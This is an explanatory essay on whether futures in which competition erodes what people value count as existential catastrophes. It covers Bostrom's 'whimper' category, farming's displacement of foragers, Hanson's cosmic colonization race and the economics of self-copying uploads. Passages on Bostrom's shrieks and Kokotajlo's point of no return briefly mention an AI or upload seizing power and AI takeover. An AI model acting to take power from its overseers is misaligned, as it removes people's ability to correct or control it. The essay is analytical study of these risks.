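# Futures Whose Values Erode Through Competition, and Whether They Count as Existential Catastrophes

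## Existential catastrophe and selection on values: the concepts needed

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or the permanent loss of most of the value its future could have had. Most writing on existential catastrophe concerns extinction, or a takeover by AI systems that nobody controls. Since 2002, a smaller literature has considered slower changes, in which intelligent life survives and prospers but competition alters it over generations until it cares little about what people now value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named one class of these futures "whimpers" that year. Later authors have renamed, divided and redefined the class, and not all of them count it as a kind of existential catastrophe.

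Suppose, as an extreme case, that a million years from now a civilization descended from ours fills the galaxy. Its members are intelligent and very numerous, their technology works, and nothing threatens them. But they have no friendships or music, they are curious only about what their work requires, and perhaps they have no conscious experience at all. Humanity has survived in the sense that it has descendants, but someone who cared about humanity because of the friendships and the music would find it hard to say what exactly has survived.

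*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of research on existential risk, discusses Olaf Stapledon's novel about two billion years of future human evolution, in which a second human species descends from 35 survivors of the first. *Homo sapiens* dies out but its lineage continues, and few people would call that a catastrophe merely because the descendants are a different species. Accordingly, *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) lists two separate questions: whether Earth-originating life will go extinct, and whether human biology will change so much that our descendants become posthuman. Value-shifted descendants, meaning biological, uploaded or artificial successors whose values differ greatly from ours, raise a further problem, because their line can continue while the reasons for caring about it disappear.

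### Potential, drift and erosion

Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Potential means the range of good futures still open to humanity and its descendants. A civilization stuck forever under a world tyranny has lost most of its potential, even if everyone is alive and fed. Losing its cities and libraries would leave most of that potential intact if it could rebuild them. Permanence is the hardest condition to meet. A terrible thousand years followed by a full recovery would not qualify, however many people suffered.

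Value drift is any change over generations in what the dominant agents care about, good or bad. Because the term is neutral, the bad case needs a separate name. The spread of the belief that slavery is wrong was value drift, and many slaveholders would have regarded it as ruin. Bostrom similarly writes of technological "development" rather than "progress", because more capability does not by definition make things go better.

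Value erosion is the permanent and drastic loss of potential through competitive pressure. The AI governance scholar Allan Dafoe coined the term, according to Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper on futures that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future may still have positive value. On Assadi's reading, it only has to fall dramatically short of what would ideally have been possible.

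Value erosion can occur without anyone's values changing. Assadi allows for futures in which competition changes what actors want, changes which kind of actor dominates, or simply leads actors to impose large losses on one another. If states all detested their arms race but could never leave it, value erosion would occur even though their values stayed the same. Values can also drift without eroding, as they would in a world that slowly became kinder.

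### Three conditions for selection

The worry about competition rests on evolutionary reasoning that isn't specific to genes. Selection operates on a population whenever its members differ (variation), new members tend to resemble the ones they come from (inheritance), and some variants spread faster than others because of how they differ (different rates of spread). If all three conditions hold for long enough, the population comes to consist mostly of the variants that spread fastest, even if nobody intends this or changes their mind.

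A small difference in growth rate can be enough for one set of values to displace another. Suppose that one family line in a thousand spends nothing on festivals and, as a result, grows 1 per cent faster per generation than the others. If children always copy their parents, the ratio of abstainers to everyone else after *t* generations is (1/999) × 1.01^*t*. After 1,000 generations, abstainers make up about 95 per cent of the population. That takes 25,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years, but less than three years for software that copies itself once a day.

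Firms can meet the conditions. They differ in how they pay staff, how long they make them work and how they treat customers. Training and imitation preserve their routines after staff leave, and profitable firms open branches while unprofitable ones close. This is the same process of selection, though probably a weak and noisy one, because new branches resemble old ones much less closely than children resemble their parents. States can also meet the conditions. They differ in their taxes, armies and laws, and they pass these on to later governments. Stronger states have often absorbed their neighbours or frightened them into imitation.

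In cultures, inheritance happens through teaching. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, distinguish vertical transmission, in which parents pass a practice to their children, from horizontal transmission, in which people learn it from peers in another population. Horizontal transmission lets a practice spread much faster than the people who invented it. Bostrom defines technology broadly as useful information that a culture can transmit, including language and double-entry bookkeeping, and observes that it has tended to accumulate from one generation to the next.

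Software would meet the conditions best. An upload is a mind copied from a biological brain and run on a computer. None exists, but the owner of one could copy it as exactly as any other file, edit the copies, and run more of whichever copy did the most profitable work. Assadi, discussing digital minds in general, suggests that uncontrolled competition might give them a greater ability to focus, more joy in their work, or more fear of doing it badly. The difference between joy and fear matters a good deal to the digital minds, but competition would not select for joy over fear if both produced the same output.

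A practice can persist through inheritance alone, without being selected for. Assadi points out that some constitutions and many features of the world religions have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. He also argues that fast technological change weakens selection, because a practice that wins at one level of technology may lose at the next before it has had time to take over. If he is right, selection among institutions is probably weaker today than it would be if technology stopped changing.

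A single power could also remove the third condition. Bostrom calls this a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a global dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful AI system. No rival can punish a singleton for banning a practice that would otherwise spread, though it may not ban the right practices.

### The spread of farming

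The spread of farming is the standard historical example of competition determining how people live. According to Assadi, farmers got more food from the same amount of land than foragers did, so their communities grew larger and tended to win when population growth led to conflict over territory. Foragers had to move away, take up farming or die. After thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer, although early farmers ate worse and carried more disease than the foragers they replaced, and nobody had chosen the outcome. The evidence is stronger for some of the account's three claims than for others.

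Later work has mostly strengthened the claim that farmers displaced foragers, at least in Europe. Assadi relies on a 1991 genetic study by Robert Sokal and colleagues, and calls displacement a plausible interpretation of it. At the time, archaeologists still disagreed about whether farmers had moved into Europe or local foragers had learned farming from their neighbours. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* reports that ancient DNA has since shifted the debate decisively towards migration, and traces the first European farmers to western Anatolia and the Aegean from about 8,600 years ago.

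LaPolice and colleagues tried to estimate how many foragers converted to farming. They simulated individuals who moved, mated, competed for food and died on a map of Europe, and looked for settings that reproduced both the speed at which farming advanced, about a kilometre a year, and the mixture of farmer and forager ancestry in the remains of 618 Neolithic people. The ancestry was far more useful for estimating conversion than the speed, which was almost no help. In a simpler version of the model, learning at a rate of about 0.1 per generation was enough to push the incoming farmers' share of ancestry below half, whereas ancient DNA puts that share above 75 per cent across Neolithic Europe. The team concludes that fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager in any year, and that the two groups rarely had children together.

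This evidence supports displacement more than conquest, because DNA shows who had descendants but not why others had fewer. In the model, the foragers start at a twentieth of the farmers' population density and are displaced through births and competition for land. Fast population growth on one side is enough for selection, with or without battles. Displacement did not happen everywhere, though. Anatolian foragers took up farming before it spread outward, and the eastern Baltic kept its population and much of its hunting for thousands of years.

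The claim about health needs more correction. The classic evidence is a 1984 volume edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos. Drawing on a later review, Discover's *Grain, disease, and innovation* reports that health declined in 19 of the volume's 21 societies that took up farming. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* also cites a systematic review in which skeletons became shorter in 14 separate analyses from several continents, though it adds that height held steady or rose in some places.

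Part of the trouble is timing. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements of 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions. In several regions, people had been getting smaller well before anyone farmed. In the Levant and China, where people domesticated plants locally and kept foraging for a long time, body size stayed roughly stable through the change to farming. In central and northern Europe, it later increased, at about the time the ability to digest milk in adulthood became common. The pooled figures are also limited because the oldest skeletons come mainly from Europe and southwest Asia.

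If migrants replaced the foragers, some of the fall in height may also reflect different genes rather than hardship. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found a sharp drop in genetically predicted height when farming arrived. To account for genetic differences, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights expected from their DNA. Relative to that expectation, Neolithic people were 3.82 cm shorter than earlier people (P = 0.040). Once the analysis also allowed for overall ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm and was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.120).

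So early farmers tended to be less healthy, but not in every region, and height is only a proxy for health. Clark Larsen, whose 1995 review Assadi cites, edited the paper by Stock and colleagues for its journal and still holds the general view. In Ohio State University's *How the last 12000 years have shaped what humans are today*, he lists more infectious disease, a more limited diet and more conflict among the effects of farming, along with what he calls plenty of good.

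The most important point for the argument about selection is that health and population size could move in opposite directions. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, a study of the central Mediterranean, found that early farmers had smaller bodies while their population grew. One explanation it offers is that women had children at shorter intervals, so energy went into reproduction at the expense of growth. A way of life that produces more surviving children spreads, and the health of those children affects its spread only through how many children they have in turn.

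The remaining claim, that nobody chose farming, is true of the overall outcome but not of individual decisions. Anatolian foragers who planted their first crops presumably had reasons, and parents may have wanted the larger families. But no one could choose a world almost without foragers. Assadi argues that global coordination was impossible with Stone Age technology, which is hard to dispute. Assadi also argues that most people would probably have rejected the outcome if they could have voted on it, but this is a guess, since foragers left no record of their preferences about the distant future. Jared Diamond once called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was no mistake, because no one made the decision.

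### Likely, bad, or covered by the definition

The farming example also shows why three questions about competitive futures need separate answers.

How likely such a future is depends on how long the conditions for selection hold and whether anyone gains the power to suspend them. This is an empirical question, and one can study it without judging whether the future would be good. Assadi deliberately leaves that judgment open in his definition of unchosen futures.

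Whether it would be bad is a moral question. The shift to farming made many of the people who lived through it sicker. It also supported a population that grew, on Bostrom's figures, from about 5 million foragers 10,000 years ago to about 200 million people by the year 1. Eventually it led to writing, medicine and most of what their descendants value. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, describe a gradual recovery in health over some 6,000 years in central and southeast Europe. A forager of the time and a modern reader could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the change was a disaster.

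Whether such a future counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how the term is defined. The galactic civilization without music or friendship does not count if the term covers only the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. It may count if the term also covers the loss of that life's potential, depending on whose idea of a good future sets the standard. A forecaster who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 5 per cent may therefore think value erosion improbable, think it likely but harmless, or be using a definition that leaves it out, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone.

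## 2002: Bostrom's "whimper" category

The concept of existential risk covered more than extinction from the start. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) introduced the definition he still used in 2003, which includes the drastic and permanent loss of potential as well as annihilation. He also sorted dangers in a grid by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal.

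Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, points out that the 2002 paper defines "existential risk" in more than one way. The difference matters for descendants whose values have changed. In the grid, a risk is terminal if it annihilates its targets or cripples them so badly that they can no longer hope to live "the sort of life they aspire to". These descendants may be living the life they aspire to, so their situation counts as terminal only if our aspirations are the standard. The more prominent definition, in terms of potential, avoids this problem because it doesn't mention anyone's aspirations, but it leaves "potential" undefined.

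### The four classes

Bostrom divided existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. The names come partly from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and partly from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman. Three of the four definitions refer to posthumanity, by which he means a society of technologically enhanced beings that humans might one day become, with much greater abilities and much longer lives.

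| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate | Someone releases self-replicating nanobots that eat the biosphere |
| Crunch | Human life continues, but humanity can never become posthuman | After a collapse, the survivors lack the easily mined coal, oil and minerals they need to rebuild |
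| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arises, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable | One upload makes itself superhuman, takes power and remakes the world to suit itself |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilization arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses all or nearly all of what we value | Evolution erodes our core values |

### What counts as a whimper

A future counts as a whimper only if a posthuman civilization arises first, which excludes some futures in which selection causes the harm. Bostrom considers the possibility that less intellectually talented people will have more children, until humanity becomes more fertile and less intelligent. Selection would then have gradually destroyed much of humanity's potential, but he lists the case as a crunch because posthumanity never arrives. He doesn't expect it to happen, since IQ scores had been rising for a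 century and human genetic evolution is probably too slow to matter. It is less clear how the condition applies to machines that replace us, since they would not obviously be something we had become. But his outline of an evolutionary whimper has machine intelligences reproducing and evolving alongside uploads, so he probably meant to include them.

The change must also be gradual. Bostrom sets no minimum duration, and his examples suggest that the size of the civilization matters as much as the cause of its destruction. In one speculative example, a physics experiment tips our region of space into a lower energy state, creating a bubble of destruction that expands at the speed of light. This would be a bang if human physicists did it in the near future, but a whimper if aliens did it after our descendants had spread across many galaxies, because the bubble would take so long to reach all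 of them.

Irrevocability does the same work as permanence in the general definition, and excludes any decline from which the civilization later recovers.

The remaining condition concerns how much is lost, which Bostrom measures against what the civilization could have achieved, not against what exists today. A future with a thousand times as much friendship as the present could therefore be a whimper if the same resources could have supported a trillion times as much. A civilization that flourishes for as long as physics allows and then runs out of usable energy does not end in a whimper, because humanity realizes a good part of its potential before everything we value disappears for good.

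This comparison makes cases involving minorities hard to classify. Suppose the people who keep our values own one star system forever, under perfectly enforced property rights, while people who care about nothing we value settle a billion others. The first group keeps everything it owned, but its share of the total shrinks. Bostrom thinks whether this is a whimper depends on how much potential is wasted in the other systems. If property rights were weaker, the group might also lose its own system and die out, which would clearly be a whimper if nobody else shared its values.

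Bostrom's whimper category allows only a "minuscule" amount of what was achievable to survive, while his general definition of existential risk requires only a drastic loss. A slow decline to a fifth of what was achievable might therefore be an existential disaster without being a whimper. It would hardly fit the "extremely narrow band" of a shriek either, so the four classes may not cover everything that the definition covers. Later authors have not settled how much must be lost. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, leaves the threshold vague but requires that very little of our potential remain. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) suggests a threshold of 90 per cent of the future's expected value lost, and adds that 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

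### Why the category needs a standard of value

A bang meets the first half of Bostrom's definition because it annihilates Earth-originating intelligent life. An evolutionary whimper, like the galactic civilization without music or friendship, can meet only the second half, by curtailing that life's potential. Establishing that a thriving civilization had lost its potential would require settling an ethical question, which establishing that intelligent life had died out would not.

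Bostrom acknowledges that even extinction is a disaster only on an ethical assumption. If it really were better not to exist, he writes, collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. But classifying a future as a whimper requires a different judgment, such as whether a civilization without music would be terrible. A person can accept that extinction would be terrible and still have no idea how to answer that question.

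Bostrom says that identifying shrieks also requires knowing what is desirable. For example, many people now alive would like to become posthuman themselves. If a desirable future has to include most of them, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity 80 years from now would be a shriek, because without a breakthrough in life extension or widespread cryonics nearly all of them would die first. The 150,000 deaths that occurred each day in 2002 would be part of a disaster already under way. He calls this a profound problem about value and doesn't try to resolve it, though he thinks some scenarios would be shrieks on most reasonable views.

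Bostrom describes whimpers in terms of "the things we value" rather than what is desirable, but we may value some things that aren't worth valuing. A civilization that gave those up for good reasons would not lose any potential for good. Since whimpers are supposed to be existential disasters, the sensible reading is that only the loss of things worth valuing counts. Someone then has to decide which things those are, and our descendants would presumably decide differently from us.

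The border between shrieks and whimpers is also less clear than the table suggests. In each shriek that Bostrom describes, a powerful agent (an upload, a badly programmed superintelligence or an intolerant world government) imposes its preferences on everyone else, while in an evolutionary whimper nobody does. But the definition of a whimper refers to a gradual change of direction and does not exclude a deliberate one. A world government that began by allowing nearly every good thing and then banned them one at a time over ten thousand years would seem to fit both classes.

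Bostrom expects posthuman evolution to be fast, because uploads could copy themselves almost instantly and redesign themselves in advance of the competition. If, within a few years, competition left a population of uploads with nothing but work, the cause would be the one he associates with whimpers, but it would be odd to call the change gradual, as his definition of a whimper requires. The result might fit his definition of a shriek better.

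### The listed whimpers, and why one of them was urgent

Bostrom lists three whimpers. In the first, evolution erodes "our potential or even our core values", a possibility he defends in an eleven-step argument in an appendix. He mentions a related scenario from the economist Robin Hanson, in which colonists race to settle the universe and selection favours those who use all their resources to send out more probes. The second whimper is conquest or destruction by an extraterrestrial civilization, and the third is a catch-all for anything he has not foreseen.

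The whimper class is therefore broader than value erosion. Hostile aliens could defeat our descendants even if those descendants kept their values and did not compete with one another. If the aliens killed everyone, the outcome would satisfy the first half of the definition of existential risk, which covers annihilation. Only the evolutionary whimper raises the question of how to judge descendants who survive and prosper with different values.

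Bostrom considered the erosion of values through evolution the only whimper that matters much for long-term strategy. He accepted that it might take a long time, but thought near-term decisions might put humanity on a track that inevitably leads there. Once the evolutionary process or a colonization race had begun, it could be difficult or impossible to stop, so the only feasible way to avoid the outcome might be to prevent the process from starting. He suggested that evolutionary whimpers, together with the spread of nanotechnology, might call for a coordinated global strategy more than nuclear weapons do.

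Bostrom hedges almost every step of this argument with "may" or "could". He gives no separate probability for whimpers, only a figure of at least 25 per cent for existential disasters as a whole. An obvious reply is that our descendants will know far more than we do and can deal with the problem when they meet it. He says much the same about the risk from aliens, which he leaves to future generations because we can do nothing about it now.

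The reply fails in the evolutionary case only if later generations lose the power or the wish to stop the process. Many independent groups might spread too far apart to enforce an agreement. Selection might also change what later generations care about, in which case their greater knowledge wouldn't help. Neither is certain, but both become harder to prevent the longer competition runs, which is a reason to study the problem early even if the worst of it is millions of years away.

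### When does a whimper happen?

Suppose that in the year 3000 several groups launch colonization probes that nothing can overtake, and that the last trace of anything we value disappears ten million years later. The catastrophe could be dated to the launch, when the outcome became unavoidable, or to the end, when the value was gone. Bostrom's definition of existential risk supports the earlier date because it concerns potential, which humanity lost in 3000. His definition of a whimper describes where the civilization ends up, which supports the later date, although the word "irrevocably" in that definition seems to support the earlier one.

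Ord dates an existential catastrophe to when humanity's potential is lost, even if the resulting disaster comes long afterwards. Convergence Analysis quotes him making this point about climate change. His estimates for the next 100 years therefore include any catastrophe whose point of no return falls within the century. A whimper that became unavoidable in 2090 would count towards this century's risk even if everyone alive in 2100 was rich and happy. A forecaster who dated the catastrophe to when the value disappeared would leave it out.

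Daniel Kokotajlo gives a practical reason to prefer the point of no return. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he argues that people planning to reduce AI risk should care about the day they lose the ability to do so, which could come years before AI systems hold political power. A career plan that takes ten years to have an effect is of little use if it will be too late in five. This date depends, however, on who is acting and what they can do. A colonization race might be too advanced for any single country to stop while a world government could still halt it. Kokotajlo also allows that influence over the future might fade over several years, or might have been fading for years already.

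The point of no return may also pass unnoticed. Greaves imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and uses advanced AI to make itself permanent, while the population, unaware that it is permanent, still hopes to overthrow it. Her intuition is that the catastrophe occurs at the takeover, and that discovering the truth later would only be evidence that it had happened. The same reasoning applies to a whimper, where people would have even less reason to suspect anything because the early stages might look like ordinary prosperity.

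Greaves's regime takes power at a definite time, but gradual changes may have no such moment. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes smaller disruptions that accumulate until they cross critical thresholds, and *Disempowerment spirals* compares a similar process to a city falling under the control of organized crime. The criminals intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, and each success weakens the city's ability to resist the next. At some point the city can no longer recover, though it would be hard to identify which step made the difference.

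One of the definitions that Greaves considers, though not the one she leans towards, can handle this because it compares two times instead of looking for an event. An existential catastrophe occurs between times 1 and 2 if

E₁ − E₂ > α(E₁ − X)

where E₁ and E₂ are the expected value of the future at each time, calculated from objective chances, X is what the expected value would be if humanity went painlessly extinct at time 1, and α is the fraction that has to be lost. Set X at 0 and α at one half, and suppose that the expected value falls from 90 to 30 over six centuries, by 10 points in each. The total loss is 60, which is more than half of 90, so an existential catastrophe has occurred. But no single century contains one. Even in the last, the value falls from 40 to 30, a loss of only a quarter. The question of which century the catastrophe happened in has no answer, although it certainly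 happened.

Using expected value also changes what "irrevocably" can mean. In another of Greaves's cases, a world dictatorship has only about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown before humanity dies out. If humanity's potential meant the best future still possible, the dictatorship would not have reduced it. Greaves thinks this is wrong, because nearly all the probability has moved from good futures to bad ones.

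A whimper might leave a similar small chance that the civilization would return to what it had given up. On a strict reading of Bostrom's definition, the decline would not be irrevocable until that chance was gone, perhaps millions of years after any reasonable observer had lost hope. If the civilization did recover, then on this reading there was never a whimper. Greaves could instead say that an existential catastrophe had occurred and that an equally large stroke of good fortune later reversed it.

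## 2002 to 2004: The argument that competition could remove what people value

Bostrom gave his argument for the evolutionary whimper twice. One version is the eleven steps in the 2002 appendix, which he describes as "a suggestive narrative" and not a proof. The full version is *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), which had circulated in draft since May 2001.

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that we can trust evolution and technology to keep improving things. Its basis is that evolution has led from mindless replicators to people, and technology has since made people richer and longer-lived. He objects that this past success may have been luck. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, any observers would still live on one of the exceptions, and would look back on an unbroken record of progress. And even if the progress was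 not luck, it might not continue.

To undermine the Panglossian view, he only has to show that a bad outcome is a serious possibility. He says he is not predicting one, and that we have no strong reason to think either that the necessary conditions hold or that they don't. So several objections that would damage a forecast do not refute his argument.

### From fast copying to the end of hobbies

Put together, the two versions run roughly as follows:

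1. Uploads and other machine minds could reproduce almost instantly, and some of them would want to.
2. If nobody limited reproduction, their numbers would grow faster than the economy until average income fell to about subsistence level.
3. The activities we value may not be the most productive ones, in which case an agent that spends resources on them has less left for growth, copying and defence.
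4. Agents that skip those activities would then gain on agents that keep them, whose share of all resources would shrink, perhaps to nothing.
5. A society that protected the losing side would itself fall behind societies that did not.
6. So if valued activities are a handicap, only a singleton can preserve them.

In 2002 Bostrom called the agents who continue such activities "hobbyists". In 2004 he called them eudaemonic agents, meaning agents that remain conscious and spend resources on things they value for their own sake.

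The claim about subsistence incomes looks wrong in light of the past two centuries, when population and average income both rose. Bostrom replies that income rose because the economy grew faster than the population. One reason the population didn't grow faster, he says, is that few people want descendants for their own sake. A man who did would donate to as many sperm banks as he could. Our desires led our ancestors to have enough children in their circumstances but don't maximize offspring in ours, a mismatch Bostrom calls an evolutionary disequilibrium. He thinks that if technology and society stopped changing, genes or culture would probably correct it by making people want children for their own sake or dislike contraception. As a cultural example, he cites the Hutterites, a religious sect that rejects birth control and whose women have nine children on average.

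Biology also limits how fast humans can reproduce. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes around fifteen years to mature. An upload's copy is an adult from the start, so Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less.

No economy could keep up with that, even by expanding into space. A civilization that spread in every direction at the speed of light would occupy eight times as much space after 200 years as after 100. Over those same 100 years, a population that doubled only once a year would grow by a factor of about 10^30.

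Income would fall because copying is profitable as long as a copy earns more than it costs to run. Suppose an upload earns 100 a day and spends 60 on computing power and 40 on music. Running another copy costs only 60, so copies multiply, and competition for work pushes the wage down towards 60. At that wage, an upload that still buys music cannot pay for its computing power unless it has savings or other assets. Welfare payments would not help for long, because a government that guaranteed every upload an income and let uploads copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt.

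The weakest part of the argument is the claim that what we value would be a handicap. Play evolved in humans and other primates, presumably because it was useful. Bostrom worries that nothing guarantees that the useful activities of the future will be ones we value, or even that they will involve consciousness. He sketches one future in which uploads outsource their mental functions until nobody conscious remains, and another in which conscious workers do nothing but drudgery. He concedes that roughly human-like minds might turn out to be the most efficient kind. But they may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, and nobody knows whether they would still be best once engineers could copy and recombine parts of minds. This is a fair point, but it gives no reason to expect the bad outcome over the good one.

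### A smaller share or none at all

Hobbyists could be "outcompeted" in two senses. Their share of all resources could shrink while they survive, or they could lose what they have and die out.

Suppose agents who reinvest everything grow 5 per cent richer each period, while hobbyists, who spend a little on music and friends, grow 4.5 per cent richer. The hobbyists start with 99 per cent of all wealth. After *n* periods their share is

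99 / (99 + (1.05/1.045)^*n*)

which falls to one half after about 963 periods. By then the hobbyists are some 2.6 × 10^18 times richer than when they started, and none of them need have suffered any hardship. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the reinvestors have taken space, sunlight and matter that hobbyists could have put to better use.

Wealth that depends on matter and energy cannot grow like that forever. Suppose it reaches a fixed limit after 200 periods. Whether the hobbyists survive then depends largely on how secure their property is. If owners keep what they have, the hobbyists hold about 97 per cent of all wealth from then on, so an early limit protects them. If resources can still change hands and the reinvestors keep the same relative advantage, the hobbyists' share keeps falling as before, to half at period 963 and to 1 per cent at about period 1,925. Because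 total wealth is fixed, their absolute wealth now falls too, until they can no longer support themselves and die out.

### The race for unowned stars

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) modelled a race to claim the universe, most of which has no owner. He wanted to predict how alien civilizations would behave. Astronomers had mostly relied on intuitions about what advanced societies are like.

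In the model, a ship called a seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star. A colony grows there for a time *s* and then spends its resources on launching new seeds, each of which flies a distance *x* at speed *v*. Many seeds break down on the way or hit dust grains and cosmic rays. If every oasis ahead is still empty, the expected number of successful daughter colonies is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is what the colony can spend on seeds after paying for the launch facility, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number that must set out for one to arrive. A generation takes T = *s* + *x*/*v*, with the time needed for stopping counted in *s*, so the lineage advances at an average speed of *x*/T.

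Suppose one lineage has a G of 10. It could stay at each oasis for less time, or send its seeds farther, and accept fewer survivors. As long as G stayed above 1, its numbers would still grow, and it would reach the empty oases before its rivals. The only unbeatable strategy has the highest *x*/T at which G is still at least 1. At a stable frontier, then, only one seed from each oasis survives on average, even if the colony launches a trillion.

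Frontier colonies therefore have no resources to spare for hobbies. A colony that diverted 1 per cent of its seed budget to festivals would have 0.99 successors on average, so its expected number of descendants would halve after 69 generations. It could avoid this decline by travelling more slowly, but faster lineages would then take the oases ahead of it.

Hanson expects large quiet regions with vast unused resources behind the frontier, because stragglers would hurry to catch up and would not bother with slow projects. The title, which suggests that the colonists use everything up, is therefore not quite accurate. Leaving those stars idle is also a loss for anyone who hoped they would support good lives, although a later civilization might still use them.

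The result requires colonists whose values differ or mutate, colonies free to act on those values, enough time for selection to work, and no enforcement of property rights in empty oases. Hanson thinks such rights would be very hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. In a March 1998 email, he added that enforcement could only slow colonization, so cheaters would get ahead, and the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Wei Dai, who was corresponding with him about the paper, suggested that regions that controlled their own territory might need to race only at their borders. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out.

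The effect of selection also depends heavily on the number of generations. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that the colonists in Hanson's model make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Settlement by long-range probes would take only a few. After five generations, the colony with the festivals would still have about 95 per cent as many expected descendants as a stricter rival, and luck could easily outweigh this difference.

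### Art as a signal

People have long danced, joked and told stories despite plenty of competition. A common explanation is that these displays are hard-to-fake signals. A peacock with an enormous tail must be healthy to survive with it, and someone who can make a room laugh is probably clever. If future agents also need to prove their qualities to one another, art and play might survive because they are useful as signals.

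Bostrom doubts that we can count on this. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates. Future agents might also have more efficient ways to prove themselves. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most showing off pointless. Some costly signals are also not worth having. At potlatch ceremonies, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth, and gang violence can be a signal too.

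The point about mates is the least convincing of these, since a good deal of display has nothing to do with sex. Bostrom himself quotes an author who counts the Moon landings as a prestige contest between nations. The point about auditors is stronger, because a reliable signal only has to be difficult for liars to send, and competition would favour whichever one demands the fewest resources from the honest. Art might still win in some cases, perhaps where the quality being signalled is taste or originality, which an audit would miss. That is a reason for hope, but far from enough to justify the confidence that Bostrom is attacking.

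### Whether property rights are enough

Bostrom gives several reasons for doubting the objection that a free market might strike a reasonable balance between enjoyment and growth. According to this objection, hobbyists who value their way of life can pay for it out of their own resources, and we don't usually think a government must tax investment to make sure people enjoy themselves.

The most obvious problem is that someone may violate the property rights. Powerful reinvestors could seize property in a coup, steal it little by little, or lobby for laws that favour them. Hobbyists could do the same, but they are less productive, so they would probably lose more than they gained. Even if the rights were perfectly enforced, reinvestors could still expand into the unclaimed universe.

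Secure property rights also don't keep owners' values from changing. If some hobbyists gradually lose interest in music, or have offspring who never cared for it, their property will serve other priorities unless as many people convert in the opposite direction. Uploads could avoid copying errors by checking each copy against the original, but they would still learn, grow and acquire new abilities, with effects nobody could fully predict. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" as a partial defence. Before changing yourself, you would authorize a trusted agent, perhaps an unmodified copy of you, to undo the change if your earlier self would have rejected it. This might work for a single modification, but over millions of years someone would also have to keep the trusted agents from changing.

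A free-rider problem could also cause hobbyists to disappear. A million agents might each be willing to give up 1 per cent of their wealth to make sure hobbyists exist in the distant future, provided the others did too. But each contribution alone makes almost no difference, so each agent spends the money on something else and the hobbyists disappear.

Hobbyists might still survive. Bostrom concedes that even an all-out war over resources would probably not set all the hobbyists against all the reinvestors. Alliances would include members of both groups and shift over time, and agents with advanced technology might be able to scan one another's minds and commit themselves to an alliance permanently. Some hobbyists might then join the winning side early and be safe for good. Plants and animals cannot make such agreements, so the ecological rule that the less efficient of two species competing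 for the same niche tends to die out may not apply to hobbyists.

### Patient altruists

Another objection is that caring about something other than growth does not slow an agent down. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues that anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive and acquire resources first, whatever they eventually want to do with them. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people would be foolish to start making people happy while a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself expands unchecked. Both should grow as fast as they can. Selection would then favour patience, but not selfishness over altruism.

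Carl Shulman had made a similar argument about space colonization in 2012. It implies that an altruist's probe in Hanson's race can fly as fast as anyone's and needs to carry only one extra thing, instructions for what to do when the race is over. If the instructions slowed the probe by one part in a billion, it would be 10 light-years behind after 10 billion light-years, which is small compared with the random delays of such a journey. The expansion of the universe also puts distant galaxies out of reach, so the race cannot go on long enough for a tiny handicap to decide it.

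In *The Future of Darwinism*, Brian Tomasik (2013), who writes about reducing suffering, agrees that far-sighted altruists might remain competitive, so selection might not eliminate altruism entirely. But he expects altruism to remain a minority value, because companies, states and rich individuals can plan ahead too, and an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason to be patient as any altruist. He also suspects that much of today's altruism comes from emotions that evolved as by-products of other traits, and that competition could eliminate them. He holds these views tentatively because he thinks it is easy to build convincing theoretical arguments for opposite conclusions about the far future.

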